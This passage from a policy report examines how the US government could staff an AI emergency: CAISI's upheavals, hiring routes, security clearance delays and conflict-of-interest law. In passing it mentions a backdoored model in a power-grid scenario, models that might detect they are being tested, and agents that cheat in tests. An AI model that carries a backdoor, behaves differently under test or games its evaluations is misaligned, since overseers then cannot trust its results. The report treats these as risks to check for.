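Clayton's experience is in corporate law, financial regulation, cybersecurity and national security. *Who is Jay Clayton?*, in the Financial Express, points out that he is not an AI researcher. That may not matter for a coordinator, who can give orders across agencies that a NIST manager cannot. But he will need technical advice, and the team best placed to give it has had a difficult year.

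### Politics and CAISI

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns held the post for only days in April. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since run CAISI as well, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

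Burns's removal may do more lasting damage than Fall's departure. Many of the people the government most needs work for frontier developers, and they may reasonably wonder whether that experience would count against them. This is only one case, though, and the administration has had a particular quarrel with Anthropic, so people from other companies may not be treated the same way.

In the same period CAISI stopped publishing its research. On 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had received an instruction to stop releasing its test results on frontier models. The instruction itself is not public, but the Associated Press confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing. The White House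 did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because criminals could use a detailed account of how well a model hacks to choose a model and decide what to try. That case is much weaker for other work CAISI has published, such as its research on how AI agents cheat in tests or its warnings about security flaws in Chinese models. Budd, a Republican, argued that publishing results helps outside researchers and steers businesses away from unsafe products.

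Keeping CAISI's methods secret also causes problems in an emergency, because outside experts then have to learn them during the crisis and might need a clearance to do so. If the methods are public, these experts can find mistakes in them beforehand and arrive already knowing how the government tests a model.

In the latest change, CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings the AI industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

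A direct line to the president may be reasonable. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommended one so that expert warnings of severe threats would reach the president quickly, but it called for Congress to write the role into law, with a named director who has a right to be heard. Staff who bring bad news have much less protection under an informal arrangement with an acting director.

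### The Homeland Security AI Corps

The Department of Homeland Security is the clearest example of a government hiring AI staff and then losing them. In 2024 it hired roughly 50 people for a new AI Corps, more than twice as many as CAISI employed a year later. O'Brien and colleagues found that some of them had since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer, which paid federal employees for some months if they agreed to leave. The corps's leader was among those who left.

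The department also disbanded its AI Safety and Security Board in March 2025, the same year it lost some of its own specialists. The board had been one of its links to outside specialists, bringing together leaders from AI companies, critical infrastructure and universities whom officials would want to consult in an emergency.

The AI Corps still gives some encouragement about recruitment. A department with a bureaucratic reputation found 50 people willing to work for federal pay. Keeping them was harder, in large part because the government decided to shrink its whole workforce, a decision that a different administration could reverse.

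### The British comparison

UK AISI shows that a government can maintain a considerably larger evaluation team than CAISI's. Its annual budget is around $80 million, according to the Associated Press, about eight times CAISI's $10 million. The British government gave it £100 million at the start, and the 2025 census of safety organisations put its technical staff at 50.

UK AISI's budget is close to the $84 million that IFP thinks CAISI needs, partly because IFP checked its staffing estimates against UK AISI's. IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does on UK AISI. That figure is of little practical use, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

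The comparison makes the American government look weaker than it is, because it compares only the two countries' evaluation teams and leaves out the national laboratories and the NSA, where much of the American expertise is. But Britain has a single well-funded team that an official can call without first working out which agency is responsible.

American officials could also call on UK AISI. NIST lists it, along with the frontier developers, among the partners that have a memorandum of understanding with CAISI. If CAISI's staff were overwhelmed, British evaluators could repeat a test or try a different one. They would be less help with an incident involving classified American systems, unless the two governments had agreed in advance what the evaluators could see.

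### What government staff can do that outsiders can't

Government staff have legal authority, access to secrets and continuity, which are the usual reasons for relying on them in an emergency. The AI specialists among them have less of all three than one might expect.

The government has strong legal powers, but mostly in offices that have few AI specialists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, which shows that it can act quickly against a model. The bureau that administers those controls is separate from CAISI, which has no such power and relies on voluntary agreements. The June executive order added no such power, and it explicitly disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*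 explains. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommended that the White House check whether existing emergency laws would cover an AI crisis and whether investigators need the power to demand documents.

This matters less if specialists work with officials who have legal powers. A CAISI evaluator can tell a Commerce official that a model is dangerous, and the official can act on it. But the evaluator needs to know which official to call, and that is a good reason to hold joint exercises.

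Access to secrets is a clearer advantage. Some government specialists can read intelligence about an attacker and, through CAISI's agreements, examine a developer's unreleased model. Few outsiders can do both. An academic may understand the model better but have no clearance, and a developer's engineer won't normally see a rival's systems. But the government's access is patchy, as CISA's wait for Mythos shows.

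Of these advantages, continuity has suffered most. Permanent staff should remember the last incident, know their counterparts elsewhere and stay to finish the repair after borrowed experts leave, but CAISI, CISA and the AI Corps have all lost people since the start of 2025. So has the office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order and lost some of its AI staff in the weeks around it. An outside team with little turnover, such as one at a national laboratory or a large nonprofit, may now know more about past incidents than the agency that calls it in.

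Government staff can still connect secret information with technical evidence and take their findings to someone who can act on them, but within days of a serious incident there will be too few of them to do the work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that he wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". That would keep its knowledge current but reduce continuity somewhat further. The US Tech Force already does something similar by placing technologists in temporary federal jobs.

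### Judging borrowed experts

An agency that borrows experts still has to decide whether to believe them. Suppose the developer's engineers tell the power-grid task force that they have removed the backdoor and the operators can switch the system back on. Where an official with no technical background might only be able to ask whether they are sure, one with the right training can ask what inputs they tried, whether the model could have detected that it was in a test, and who else has repeated the result.

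Those questions matter because AI tests are easy to misread. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that an evaluator who checks only an agent's final answer may miss a huge mistake along the way. IFP similarly says that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was flawed.

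If an outside expert claims to have found the backdoor's trigger, a government engineer can feed it to the model and watch what happens, which may take minutes. Reassurance that there is no backdoor is the hardest kind of advice to verify, because the only real check is to search again. It is also the advice that a developer with a product to protect would most like to give. To question it, an agency needs people who can run at least part of the search themselves.

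A second outside opinion helps, particularly from someone with no stake in the company, but the government still needs in-house skill to choose the second expert and decide what to do when the two disagree. O'Brien and colleagues found that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to assess specialists quickly. An agency with that problem could easily choose the most confident expert instead of the best one.

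The government would need fairly few people, because checking other people's work takes less time than doing it all, and a few good engineers could follow several outside teams at once. But they would need to manage projects as well as understand models, and people who can do both are scarce. One interviewee told O'Brien and colleagues that the government's cyber agencies have an acute shortage of staff who can run projects combining AI and cybersecurity. Borrowed experts can't easily fill that gap because they struggle to lead teams on short assignments.

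## Hiring routes and security clearances

The US government has four main ways to bring in an outside expert: a loan from the expert's employer, an appointment as an expert or consultant, a Schedule A appointment (hiring without a competitive examination), and a contract. Each excludes some people or some kinds of work that an AI emergency would probably need. For classified work, though, the security clearance usually takes longer than the hiring, so an expert who isn't already cleared is likely to miss the first months of the classified response, whichever route the agency picks.

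### Loans from universities and nonprofits

An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) is a temporary loan of staff from a university, FFRDC or nonprofit. As O'Brien and colleagues describe it, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The agency finds someone who has worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days.
2. If the lender is a nonprofit that has never taken part before, it sends proof of its tax status and the agency certifies it.
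3. The two sides negotiate the expert's duties and schedule, and who will pay.
4. Lawyers on both sides review the agreement.
5. The expert goes through vetting and starts work.

This takes three to six months on average, and sometimes a year. Negotiation and legal review might take only days for one person, but could take two weeks or more if an agency tried to borrow from many institutions at once. A nonprofit's certification is permanent and may be valid across the government, but the nonprofit can't get it until it has a candidate to lend. An agency that expects to need people from a particular nonprofit in an emergency could therefore save time later by borrowing one of them now.

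The main attraction of borrowing an expert is that the agency may not have to pay the salary. The lender can keep paying all of it, the agency can pay it, or they can split it, and a charitable foundation can cover the lender's share. Borrowed staff can also do almost any work, including running a project and setting its deadlines, but they can't supervise federal employees. An assignment can last two years and be extended once, by up to two more.

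The biggest limit is that for-profit companies can't take part, including public benefit corporations, which have a legal commitment to a public purpose. This rules out Anthropic and Google DeepMind. O'Brien and colleagues think OpenAI's position is unclear because it has both nonprofit and for-profit parts. Independent researchers are also ineligible, since they have no employer to lend them.

The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme that takes people from companies. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes extending it to AI jobs in other agencies.

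The lender can also end a loan at any time. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, advises 30 days' notice where possible but does not require it. This is a serious weakness in an emergency, because a laboratory that studies backdoors may want its specialists back when the government most needs them. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that academics can struggle to get leave for these assignments even in ordinary times.

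### Expert and consultant appointments

An agency can appoint someone from a frontier developer as an expert or consultant under a law known as section 3109, which does not restrict where the person works. Congress must authorise each agency to use it, and has done so for nearly all of them. The Food and Drug Administration is the most prominent exception.

The agency first writes down the expert's duties, and internal reviewers check that they are within the legal limits. It then sets an hourly or daily rate, taking into account the difficulty of the work and the person's qualifications, as OPM's *Expert and Consultant Pay* explains. Alternatively, the expert can waive government pay and keep drawing a salary from their employer. Someone who works only when called can keep the appointment indefinitely, so this route suits people the agency wants on standby.

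Federal regulations limit these appointees mainly in the work they can do. *5 C.F.R. Part 304* bars them from doing the work of the agency's regular employees and from filling in during staff shortages. They may lead the particular project they were brought in for, but they can't manage staff or make final policy decisions. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained that the law allowing these appointments exists to give agencies specialised advice they can't get from their own staff or from other agencies.

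Because CAISI's regular staff test models, the rule could make it hard for the agency to appoint an outside expert to do the same in an AI emergency, even if it had twenty testers and needed fifty. An agency with no AI staff would find the same appointment easier to justify. A careful job description can help, such as one that limits the expert to one kind of backdoor that nobody at the agency has studied, but someone has to write it and get it through review during the crisis.

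Agencies also have little practice doing this quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite an audit of the Federal Trade Commission, which had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021 and no documented process for finding candidates. Reviewers who handle a few cases a year could easily become a bottleneck if fifty arrived in a week.

### Schedule A and the 60-day limit

Schedule A is a set of hiring powers for jobs that agencies can't practically fill by competitive examination. It covers chaplains, lawyers and some scientists.

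The most useful part in an emergency is the power to fill a "critical hiring need". OPM's *Is there a hiring authority available to immediately fill critical positions*, written for an influenza pandemic, confirms that agencies can use it without asking OPM first. Under *Implementation Guidelines*, an older federal hiring guide, the agency establishes the need, decides what qualifications the job requires and appoints a suitable person for 30 days. It can extend the appointment once, for another 30 days.

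This route doesn't require the agreement with a lending organization that the IPA does, and the expert can do the same work as regular staff. O'Brien and colleagues think an agency could make such an appointment in days or a couple of weeks, although Schedule A hiring more often takes weeks or months.

However, nobody can serve by this route for more than 60 days in any 12-month period. That might be enough to find out how a jailbreak works, but probably not to replace a compromised system across several power grids. The route is also unsuitable for standby, because the count starts at appointment and training uses up some of the days. The older guide tells agencies to work out during the appointment how they will meet any longer need. An agency could, for example, bring in a university researcher under Schedule A and use the 60 days to negotiate an IPA loan.

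Other parts of Schedule A allow longer appointments. One lets agencies hire university faculty for up to 130 working days a year, and another covers scientific and technical experts who consult occasionally. OPM can also create new Schedule A powers without going to Congress, so it could write one for AI emergencies, with a longer limit, much more easily than anyone could change the IPA's ban on companies.

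### Contracts

An agency can also hire a company or other organisation to supply the experts. The American Bar Association's *Section 3109 as Statutory Authority* explains that an expert must be either an appointed employee or a contractor, and that OPM's rules on expert appointments do not cover contracts. Contractors are therefore exempt from the pay ceiling for experts and the ban on doing regular employees' work.

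Normally the agency writes a statement of work, advertises it, compares bids and chooses a supplier. This process can take up to two years. In an emergency, a contracting officer can declare an "unusual and compelling urgency", which allows the agency to skip full competition and the public notice. A losing bidder's protest then does not automatically stop the work.

Changing the work under an existing contract can be faster still. One expert whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted said many intelligence contracts allow this. But Alliant 2, the big government-wide technology contract they examined, mostly covers routine computer services, so its suppliers may not be the right people to look for a backdoor in a frontier model. If an agency already has a suitable standing contract when the crisis begins, it can order services under it within weeks, or one to two months at the slowest.

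Some agencies can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. Congress has authorized the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, to use them, but not the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. These agreements are mainly for research and prototypes, so an agency probably couldn't use one just to get more staff.

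Contractors may not perform "inherently governmental" work, which includes using discretion or making value judgements on the government's behalf. In the power-grid scenario, a contractor could search the model for a backdoor, report that the backdoor was gone and recommend switching the system back on, but a federal official would have to make any decision for the government. The agency must also have employees who can judge the contractor's work and come up with alternatives. Contractors can't direct federal employees, so if the best backdoor specialist on a task force is a contractor, they might not be allowed to run the team.

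### Comparing the routes

The delays in this table are for hiring or contracting alone. A clearance may take longer.

| | IPA loan | Expert or consultant | Schedule A | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, FFRDCs and nonprofits | Anyone, including company staff | Nearly anyone, though some parts cover only one group, such as faculty | Companies, nonprofits and other suppliers |
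| Who pays | Agency, lender or both | Agency, or the expert waives pay | Agency | Agency pays the supplier |
| Permitted work | Almost anything except supervising federal staff | Specialist work that regular employees don't do | Broad, including regular employees' work | Advice and technical work, but no inherently governmental decisions |
| Time limit | Two years, plus up to two more | None if the person works only when called | 60 days a year for a critical need; longer under other parts | Set by the contract |
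| Usual delay | Three to six months, sometimes a year | Often months, but could be faster | Weeks or months; possibly days for a critical need | Up to two years for a new competition; weeks to two months for an order under a standing contract |

For someone at a frontier developer, the realistic choices are an expert appointment, Schedule A or a contract. An agency that wants them in the first two weeks should probably try the critical-need route, provided it has another arrangement ready when that appointment ends after 60 days. For a university or nonprofit researcher needed for a year, the IPA is usually better, because the work can be broad and the researcher's home institution can keep paying them.

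If these experts keep their outside jobs, federal ethics law may restrict what they can work on, even if they qualify as special government employees, who face somewhat lighter rules.

### Federal pay limits

In 2025, an expert or consultant could earn at most the top base rate on the ordinary federal pay scale, about $163,000 a year or $625 a day. With extra pay for expensive areas, the highest salary on that scale was $195,200, according to the America First Policy Institute. Bonuses could raise an employee's total pay to $250,600.

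OPM can lift the last pay ceiling for particular jobs through "critical position pay". The Pentagon can also pay a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside the normal range. The institute wants Congress to give other agencies a similar power, for up to 20 AI experts each.

In an emergency, the pay ceiling would matter most to independent researchers, who have no outside salary to keep. Some might find $625 a day attractive.

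### Clearance levels and how vetting works

The main clearance levels for AI emergency work are Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence also requires approval for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which agencies keep in separate systems with their own access controls. Experts working with the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories may need the department's L or Q access. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) groups L with Secret and Q with Top Secret for background checks.

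Vetting has three stages. The applicant first fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints (initiation). Investigators then check records and may interview the applicant's relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours (investigation). Finally, officials decide whether the findings are acceptable (adjudication). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, but most agencies make the final decision on their own employees.

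Small mistakes can delay vetting. DCSA sends back 2.9% of cases for problems such as missing fingerprints, and each takes an average of 12.5 days to fix, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting.

A company that has never done classified work also needs its own clearance. In 2026 DCSA set a goal of vetting 90% of companies within 14 days, but current vetting times may not meet it.

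### How long a clearance takes

O'Brien and colleagues say that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that Top Secret with SCI access takes at least six months and often a year or more. Official averages for 2026 are mostly shorter, but they cover different groups of people and use different counting methods. The contractor figures below are from ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances.

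| Average time from start to finish | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| All federal personnel, fastest 90% of cases, April to June 2026 (projected) | 82 days | 146 days |
| Defence contractors, all cases, mid-2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Official target | 40 days | 75 days |

The first row also covers military recruits and some sensitive jobs that don't involve classified information. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) argues that the large number of recruits makes government-wide averages very different from those for contractors. An AI researcher in their thirties with foreign colleagues and a history of international travel is not much like a typical recruit, so the contractor figures may be the better guide.

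For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than investigation. A Top Secret case averages 97 days in investigation and 126 in adjudication, so hiring more investigators would help with less than half of the wait.

The average wait for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened between fiscal 2022 and 2025, according to GAO, but then shortened. The Performance Accountability Council's government-wide average for the fastest 90% of cases in the Top Secret tier fell from 201 days in the quarter to June 2025 to a projected 146 days in the same quarter of 2026. The government also changed how it measures waits in 2026.

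Contractors' clearance times are harder to compare over time because the method of calculating them changed. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025. Those figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases, while the later figures of 243 and 197 days include them. This difference could easily account for the extra 16 days for Top Secret, but the extra 41 days for Secret are harder to explain that way.

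Older figures are even less reliable. GAO checked data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86% of the timeliness figures it analysed were wrong, a third of them by at least 20%. Much of the data the government published for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate people under new standards, which all investigating agencies are due to adopt by the end of fiscal 2027. At the end of June, DCSA largely stopped offering periodic reinvestigations and moved to continuous automated checks. These checks could help with experts on standby, because the government would learn of a problem as it arose instead of years later.

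However, the queue of cases has been growing again. It rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the quarter to June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though the later figure is 121,000 in the council's main report. With either figure, investigators could be busier than the averages suggest if an emergency happens later in the year.

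### Starting before the final decision

The council estimates that about 80% of people start work before their vetting is finished, after a preliminary determination. Officials look at the forms, the fingerprints and the most revealing records, and decide whether the remaining risk is manageable. In the quarter to June 2026, the preliminary determination took an average of 11 days in the tier that includes Secret and 24 days in the tier that includes Top Secret. The estimates rely on incomplete reports from agencies, and many of the workers have jobs that involve no secrets.

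An expert who starts work before vetting is complete still needs an interim clearance to see classified material. An agency can grant one after a first review that raises no concerns. Interviewees told O'Brien and colleagues that interim clearances can save several months. But some agencies rarely grant them, and others attach so many restrictions that the expert can do little useful work.

Agencies can reduce the need for clearances by dividing the work. If someone has published a stolen model's weights online, an uncleared specialist can study the model while cleared colleagues handle the intelligence about who stole it. This works less well for a compromised military warning system, where both the data and the model may be secret.

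### Moving a clearance between agencies

Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a transfer can take weeks or months, even when the person already holds a higher clearance than the new job needs. Agencies interpret the standards differently and run their own reviews. Contractors may have more trouble than employees.

Clearance transfers within the Pentagon are much faster, taking up to two days. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the government had no reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's clearances, so it is unclear whether fast or slow transfers are more typical.

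The difference matters because no one knows in advance which agency will lead the response. A specialist cleared by the Energy Department for a power-grid emergency might have to wait again if the NSA led the response instead. Clearances can also lapse. A contractor's employee who has gone more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance, although a recent favourable decision may speed up the process.

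### Drug use and citizenship

The government has common guidelines on past drug use, but agencies apply them very differently. Some have almost no tolerance for it, while others disregard use that ended several years ago. An agency can sometimes make an exception for a person it badly needs, but deciding case by case takes more time. Most US states have legalised marijuana for at least some purposes, so a researcher in California may have done nothing their employer or neighbours would find unusual. The uncertainty could put good candidates off applying, and an agency that wants them should say early what it will accept.

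The rule against clearing non-citizens is stricter, but the government can sometimes grant them limited access to specific classified information. One part of Schedule A also lets agencies hire them when no qualified citizen is available. These exceptions could help an agency keep one irreplaceable specialist, particularly on unclassified work, but they would be a poor way to staff a whole response.

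### Two timelines for one specialist

Suppose an agency needs a backdoor specialist who works at a frontier developer. She is a US citizen and has no clearance. The agency first contacts her on the day the crisis begins, day 0, and uses the critical-need route, which is the fastest. Hiring her takes 14 days, and preparing her building pass, computer and accounts takes 21. Her preliminary determination takes 24 days, the average, and her Top Secret clearance takes 146, the government-wide figure. The 14 and 21 days are assumptions based on ranges from O'Brien and colleagues.

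| | First contacted on day 0 | Hired and cleared beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment ready | Day 14 | Already in place |
| Pass, computer and accounts ready | Day 21 | Already in place |
| Can start unclassified work | Day 24 | Day 1 |
| Can start classified work | Day 146 | Day 1 |

The first column assumes that the agency starts the vetting, hiring paperwork, ethics review, equipment order and discussions with her employer on day 0. If the agency finished the hiring before it began the vetting, and ordered the computer last, she would not start classified work until day 181. Doing these tasks in parallel saves five weeks, but it can't shorten the clearance itself, because adjudicators need the investigators' findings before they can decide.

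The appointment in the first column is also legally limited to 60 days, so if it takes effect on day 24, it ends on day 84, about two months before her clearance arrives. A 120-day temporary appointment, another option in OPM's *What hiring flexibilities are available for agencies to quickly staff critical positions*, would end on day 144, still two days too soon. The fastest hiring route is therefore of little use for classified work unless the person already has a clearance or gets an interim one. If an interim clearance saved three months, she could see classified material from day 56, with four weeks left in the 60-day appointment.

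All of this is fairly optimistic. At the contractor average, her clearance would arrive on day 243, and SCI access could take longer still.

The prepared specialist has been through the same vetting, but she did it while working at her normal job. The agency would use an expert appointment for her because it can continue indefinitely while she waits for a call. She can start on day 1 if her employer releases her, the ethics rules allow her to work on this incident, and the agency that needs her is the one that cleared her. If a different agency is in charge, her start could be delayed by weeks, so the government should settle in advance which agencies will accept her clearance.

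Clearing people early is also cheap. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 100 specialists would cost somewhat more than $500,000, not counting the staff time needed to recruit them and keep in touch.

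## Conflict-of-interest rules for people who keep their outside jobs

Even a specialist the government has hired and cleared in advance may be unable to work on a particular emergency. If she still works for a frontier developer, the incident could affect her employer's profits and the value of her own shares, and federal law can make it a crime for her to investigate. The government can fairly easily let her keep her salary while she serves, but her shares and her ties to her employer are much harder to deal with, particularly if her employer's model failed.

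### Why short service makes conflicts worse

A researcher who leaves a company for a permanent government job gives up their salary there and can sell their shares, which leaves them little to gain from helping the company. A researcher who serves for six weeks keeps the company job, often keeps the shares, and will soon return to the same colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues expect experts in a surge to keep their outside jobs, and warn that this increases the risk of someone steering the government towards an employer's products. They also doubt that many people would sell their holdings for such a short stint.

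A conflict of interest can matter even when the expert is honest. Findings in an emergency may determine within days whether a company can keep selling its main product, and an engineer who helped build that product might be slow to suspect it.

### What the law forbids

Section 208 of the federal criminal code is the main conflict-of-interest law. Under the text in the U.S. Code, federal employees may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know that any of these has a financial interest in it:

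- the employee, or their spouse, minor child or business partner
- an organisation that they work for or help to run
- anyone with whom they are negotiating, or have an arrangement, for a future job

Taking part includes giving advice, making recommendations and investigating. An engineer who only ran tests on a model and reported the results could therefore break the law without making any decisions. Her employer's financial interests count even if she owns no shares in the company. She also couldn't get round the rule by resigning with a promise that she could come back, because the rule covers arrangements for future jobs.

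Section 209 makes it illegal for a private employer to pay a federal employee for government work, and for the employee to accept the pay. If a company kept paying an ordinary federal employee for that work, both could be committing a crime.

Section 207 applies after the employee leaves. It permanently bars them from representing anyone before the government in a matter they worked on personally and substantially, if the matter involves specific parties, such as an investigation of one company, and the government has a substantial interest in it. Six weeks' work on an incident at OpenAI could bar an engineer from ever speaking to the government about that incident on a company's behalf.

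She could still go back to her old job, but some employers read section 207 more strictly. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tell staff who have worked on a matter for the government that they can't work on it at all once they return. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the university is being extra careful, but its advice could put people off serving.

Unlike the lifetime ban, Section 208 can apply to a decision that affects a whole industry, such as a new safety rule for frontier models, even if no specific company is a party to it.

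### What special government employee status changes

An agency can designate someone a special government employee if it expects them to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The agency has to make this estimate in good faith before the person starts. The person still needs an appointment through one of the usual hiring routes. If an emergency lasts longer than expected, they keep the status for the rest of the 365-day period, and the agency then has to reconsider it.

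Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2025), citing the Office of Government Ethics, explains that a day counts towards the 130-day limit if the person receives pay for it or does more than trivial work. Someone working five days a week would reach the limit in 26 weeks, or in less than 19 if they worked seven days a week, as the start of an emergency might well require.

| | Regular federal employee | Special government employee |
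|---|---|---|
| Working on a matter that affects their own or their employer's finances (section 208) | Illegal without a waiver or exemption | Illegal without a waiver or exemption |
| Taking an outside salary for days of government work (section 209) | Illegal, unless they serve the government unpaid | Legal, even if the government also pays them |
| Taking outside pay for teaching, speaking or writing | Wider restrictions | Narrower restrictions |
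| Representing someone later in a case they worked on (section 207) | Permanent ban | Permanent ban |

The America First Policy Institute argues that AI experts hesitate to join the government because they would lose their private income and have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. It proposes a part-time reserve of technologists with special government employee status. That status would solve almost all of the pay problem by letting them keep their income, but it would do very little about the conflict of interest. Section 208 explicitly covers special government employees, so their shares could still keep them off the cases where the government most needed them.

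### An engineer with $2 million of unvested shares

Suppose a backdoor specialist at a frontier developer has $2 million of unvested shares in the company, which she will receive only if she stays for a certain time. A government agency appoints her as a special government employee and asks her to check her employer's model for a backdoor.

Section 208 forbids this for two reasons. The first is her shares, which would lose $200,000 on paper if her findings cut the company's value by 10%. The Office of Government Ethics advises that a conflict can arise as soon as an employee receives a grant of shares, even if none have vested. The second reason is that the law treats her employer's financial interest as her own, so she couldn't take the assignment even if she had no shares.

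The law allows exemptions for interests too remote or too small to affect an employee's work. The Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (1996) describes the rule that creates them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* includes exemptions for some interests in mutual funds, employee benefit plans and securities. But $2 million in the company under investigation is neither small nor remote, and an exemption for her shares would not cover her employer's interest.

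Her employer can instead send her to explain the model to the government as a company employee, without a government appointment. Section 208 wouldn't apply because she would not be a federal employee. Officials would know that she was speaking for the company and could ask someone else to check what she told them. For an incident at her own company, this is probably the best way for her to help.

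If the suspect model belongs to a rival in which she owns nothing, the answer depends on how the investigation would affect her employer. The federal ethics office's guide to the statute, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, explains that a financial interest disqualifies an employee only if there is a close causal link between the government's work and the effect on that interest.

If the rival's model defends a power grid and her employer sells nothing similar, the link between her work and her employer's finances is weak, so she could probably take the job. If her findings might force the rival to withdraw its main chatbot, customers could move to her employer within days, and an ethics lawyer could reasonably keep her off the case. Lawyers would have to make that judgement often, because only a handful of frontier developers compete for the same customers.

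Section 208 covers only financial interests. It does not address what an expert who works for one AI company would learn from inside a competitor's model before returning to her employer, and the competitor may object to that more than to a financial conflict.

### Selling the shares

The simplest way to resolve a conflict over shares is to sell them, but the engineer can't normally sell shares that haven't vested. Her employer could let them vest early. Early vesting might count as illegal outside pay for a regular federal employee, but special government employees are exempt. If the company refused, she would have to give the shares up.

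Few people would do that for temporary work. At the 2025 pay ceiling for experts of $625 a day, she could earn at most $81,250 from the government in 130 days.

Selling would also not remove her employer's interest. She could investigate the employer's model only if she also resigned, with no arrangement to return, and then she would no longer be a borrowed expert.

Divestment makes more sense for people who have already left a developer. Someone who resigned last year may still own vested shares, but the law no longer treats the developer's interests as their own. Finding a buyer may still take time, particularly if the shares don't trade publicly, so it would be better to start before an emergency.

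### Waivers

The official who appoints someone can waive section 208, but only in advance and in writing, after the person has fully disclosed the interest. The official must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. That finding would be hard to make for a $2 million stake in the company under investigation, especially if the stake was most of what the engineer owned.

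The law has an easier test for special government employees on formal advisory committees, which lets the official certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. This test is much closer to the choice an agency faces in an emergency, but it doesn't cover an engineer whom the agency appoints to analyze a model. Congress could extend the test to emergency responders. That would probably be more useful than raising their pay, though it would also give officials under pressure an easy way to approve almost anyone.

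Andrew Slavitt's waiver during the COVID-19 response is a good model for a limited waiver. Slavitt, who had interests in several Town Hall Ventures investment companies, worked on the pandemic at the White House as a special government employee. The waiver let him take part in pandemic work that might affect those companies, but not in matters where one of them was a party or represented a party (Biden White House, 2023). It was dated 20 January 2021, the administration's first day, so lawyers can have a waiver ready at the start if they know whom they are hiring.

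A similar waiver could let the engineer help with an emergency that affected the whole AI industry. It might also cover work on a rival's model, but it would not let her investigate her own employer.

### The Sacks waivers

The best-known recent waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. The White House counsel signed the cryptocurrency waiver on 5 March 2025. As quoted in The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*, it covered matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", meaning policies for the industry as a whole.

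Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). In June 2025 the White House posted a memo about his AI investments, and Axios (2025) reported that he was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta.

*Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, found that Sacks and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous and objective analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance.

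Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. This was unlikely to reassure critics much, since Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the cryptocurrency waiver.

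The number of investments is weak evidence by itself, because "ties to AI" could describe almost any technology company by 2025. The critics' better argument is that outsiders can't check the waivers. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, a senator pointed out that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside the government could verify the facts the White House relied on. Agencies must normally release a waiver on request, but they can withhold some of the information in it. Elizabeth Warren's Senate office also questioned whether Sacks was staying within 130 days a year.

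Weiss reported that the White House gave the size of the holdings Sacks had kept as a proportion of his total assets. This approach favours very rich people. A $2 million stake would be a trivial part of a billionaire's wealth but might be nearly everything an engineer had, so the billionaire would find it easier to get a waiver for the same stake. That is partly reasonable, because the engineer has more at risk. But the waiver process could then work better for wealthy investors than for the technical staff an agency needs in an emergency.

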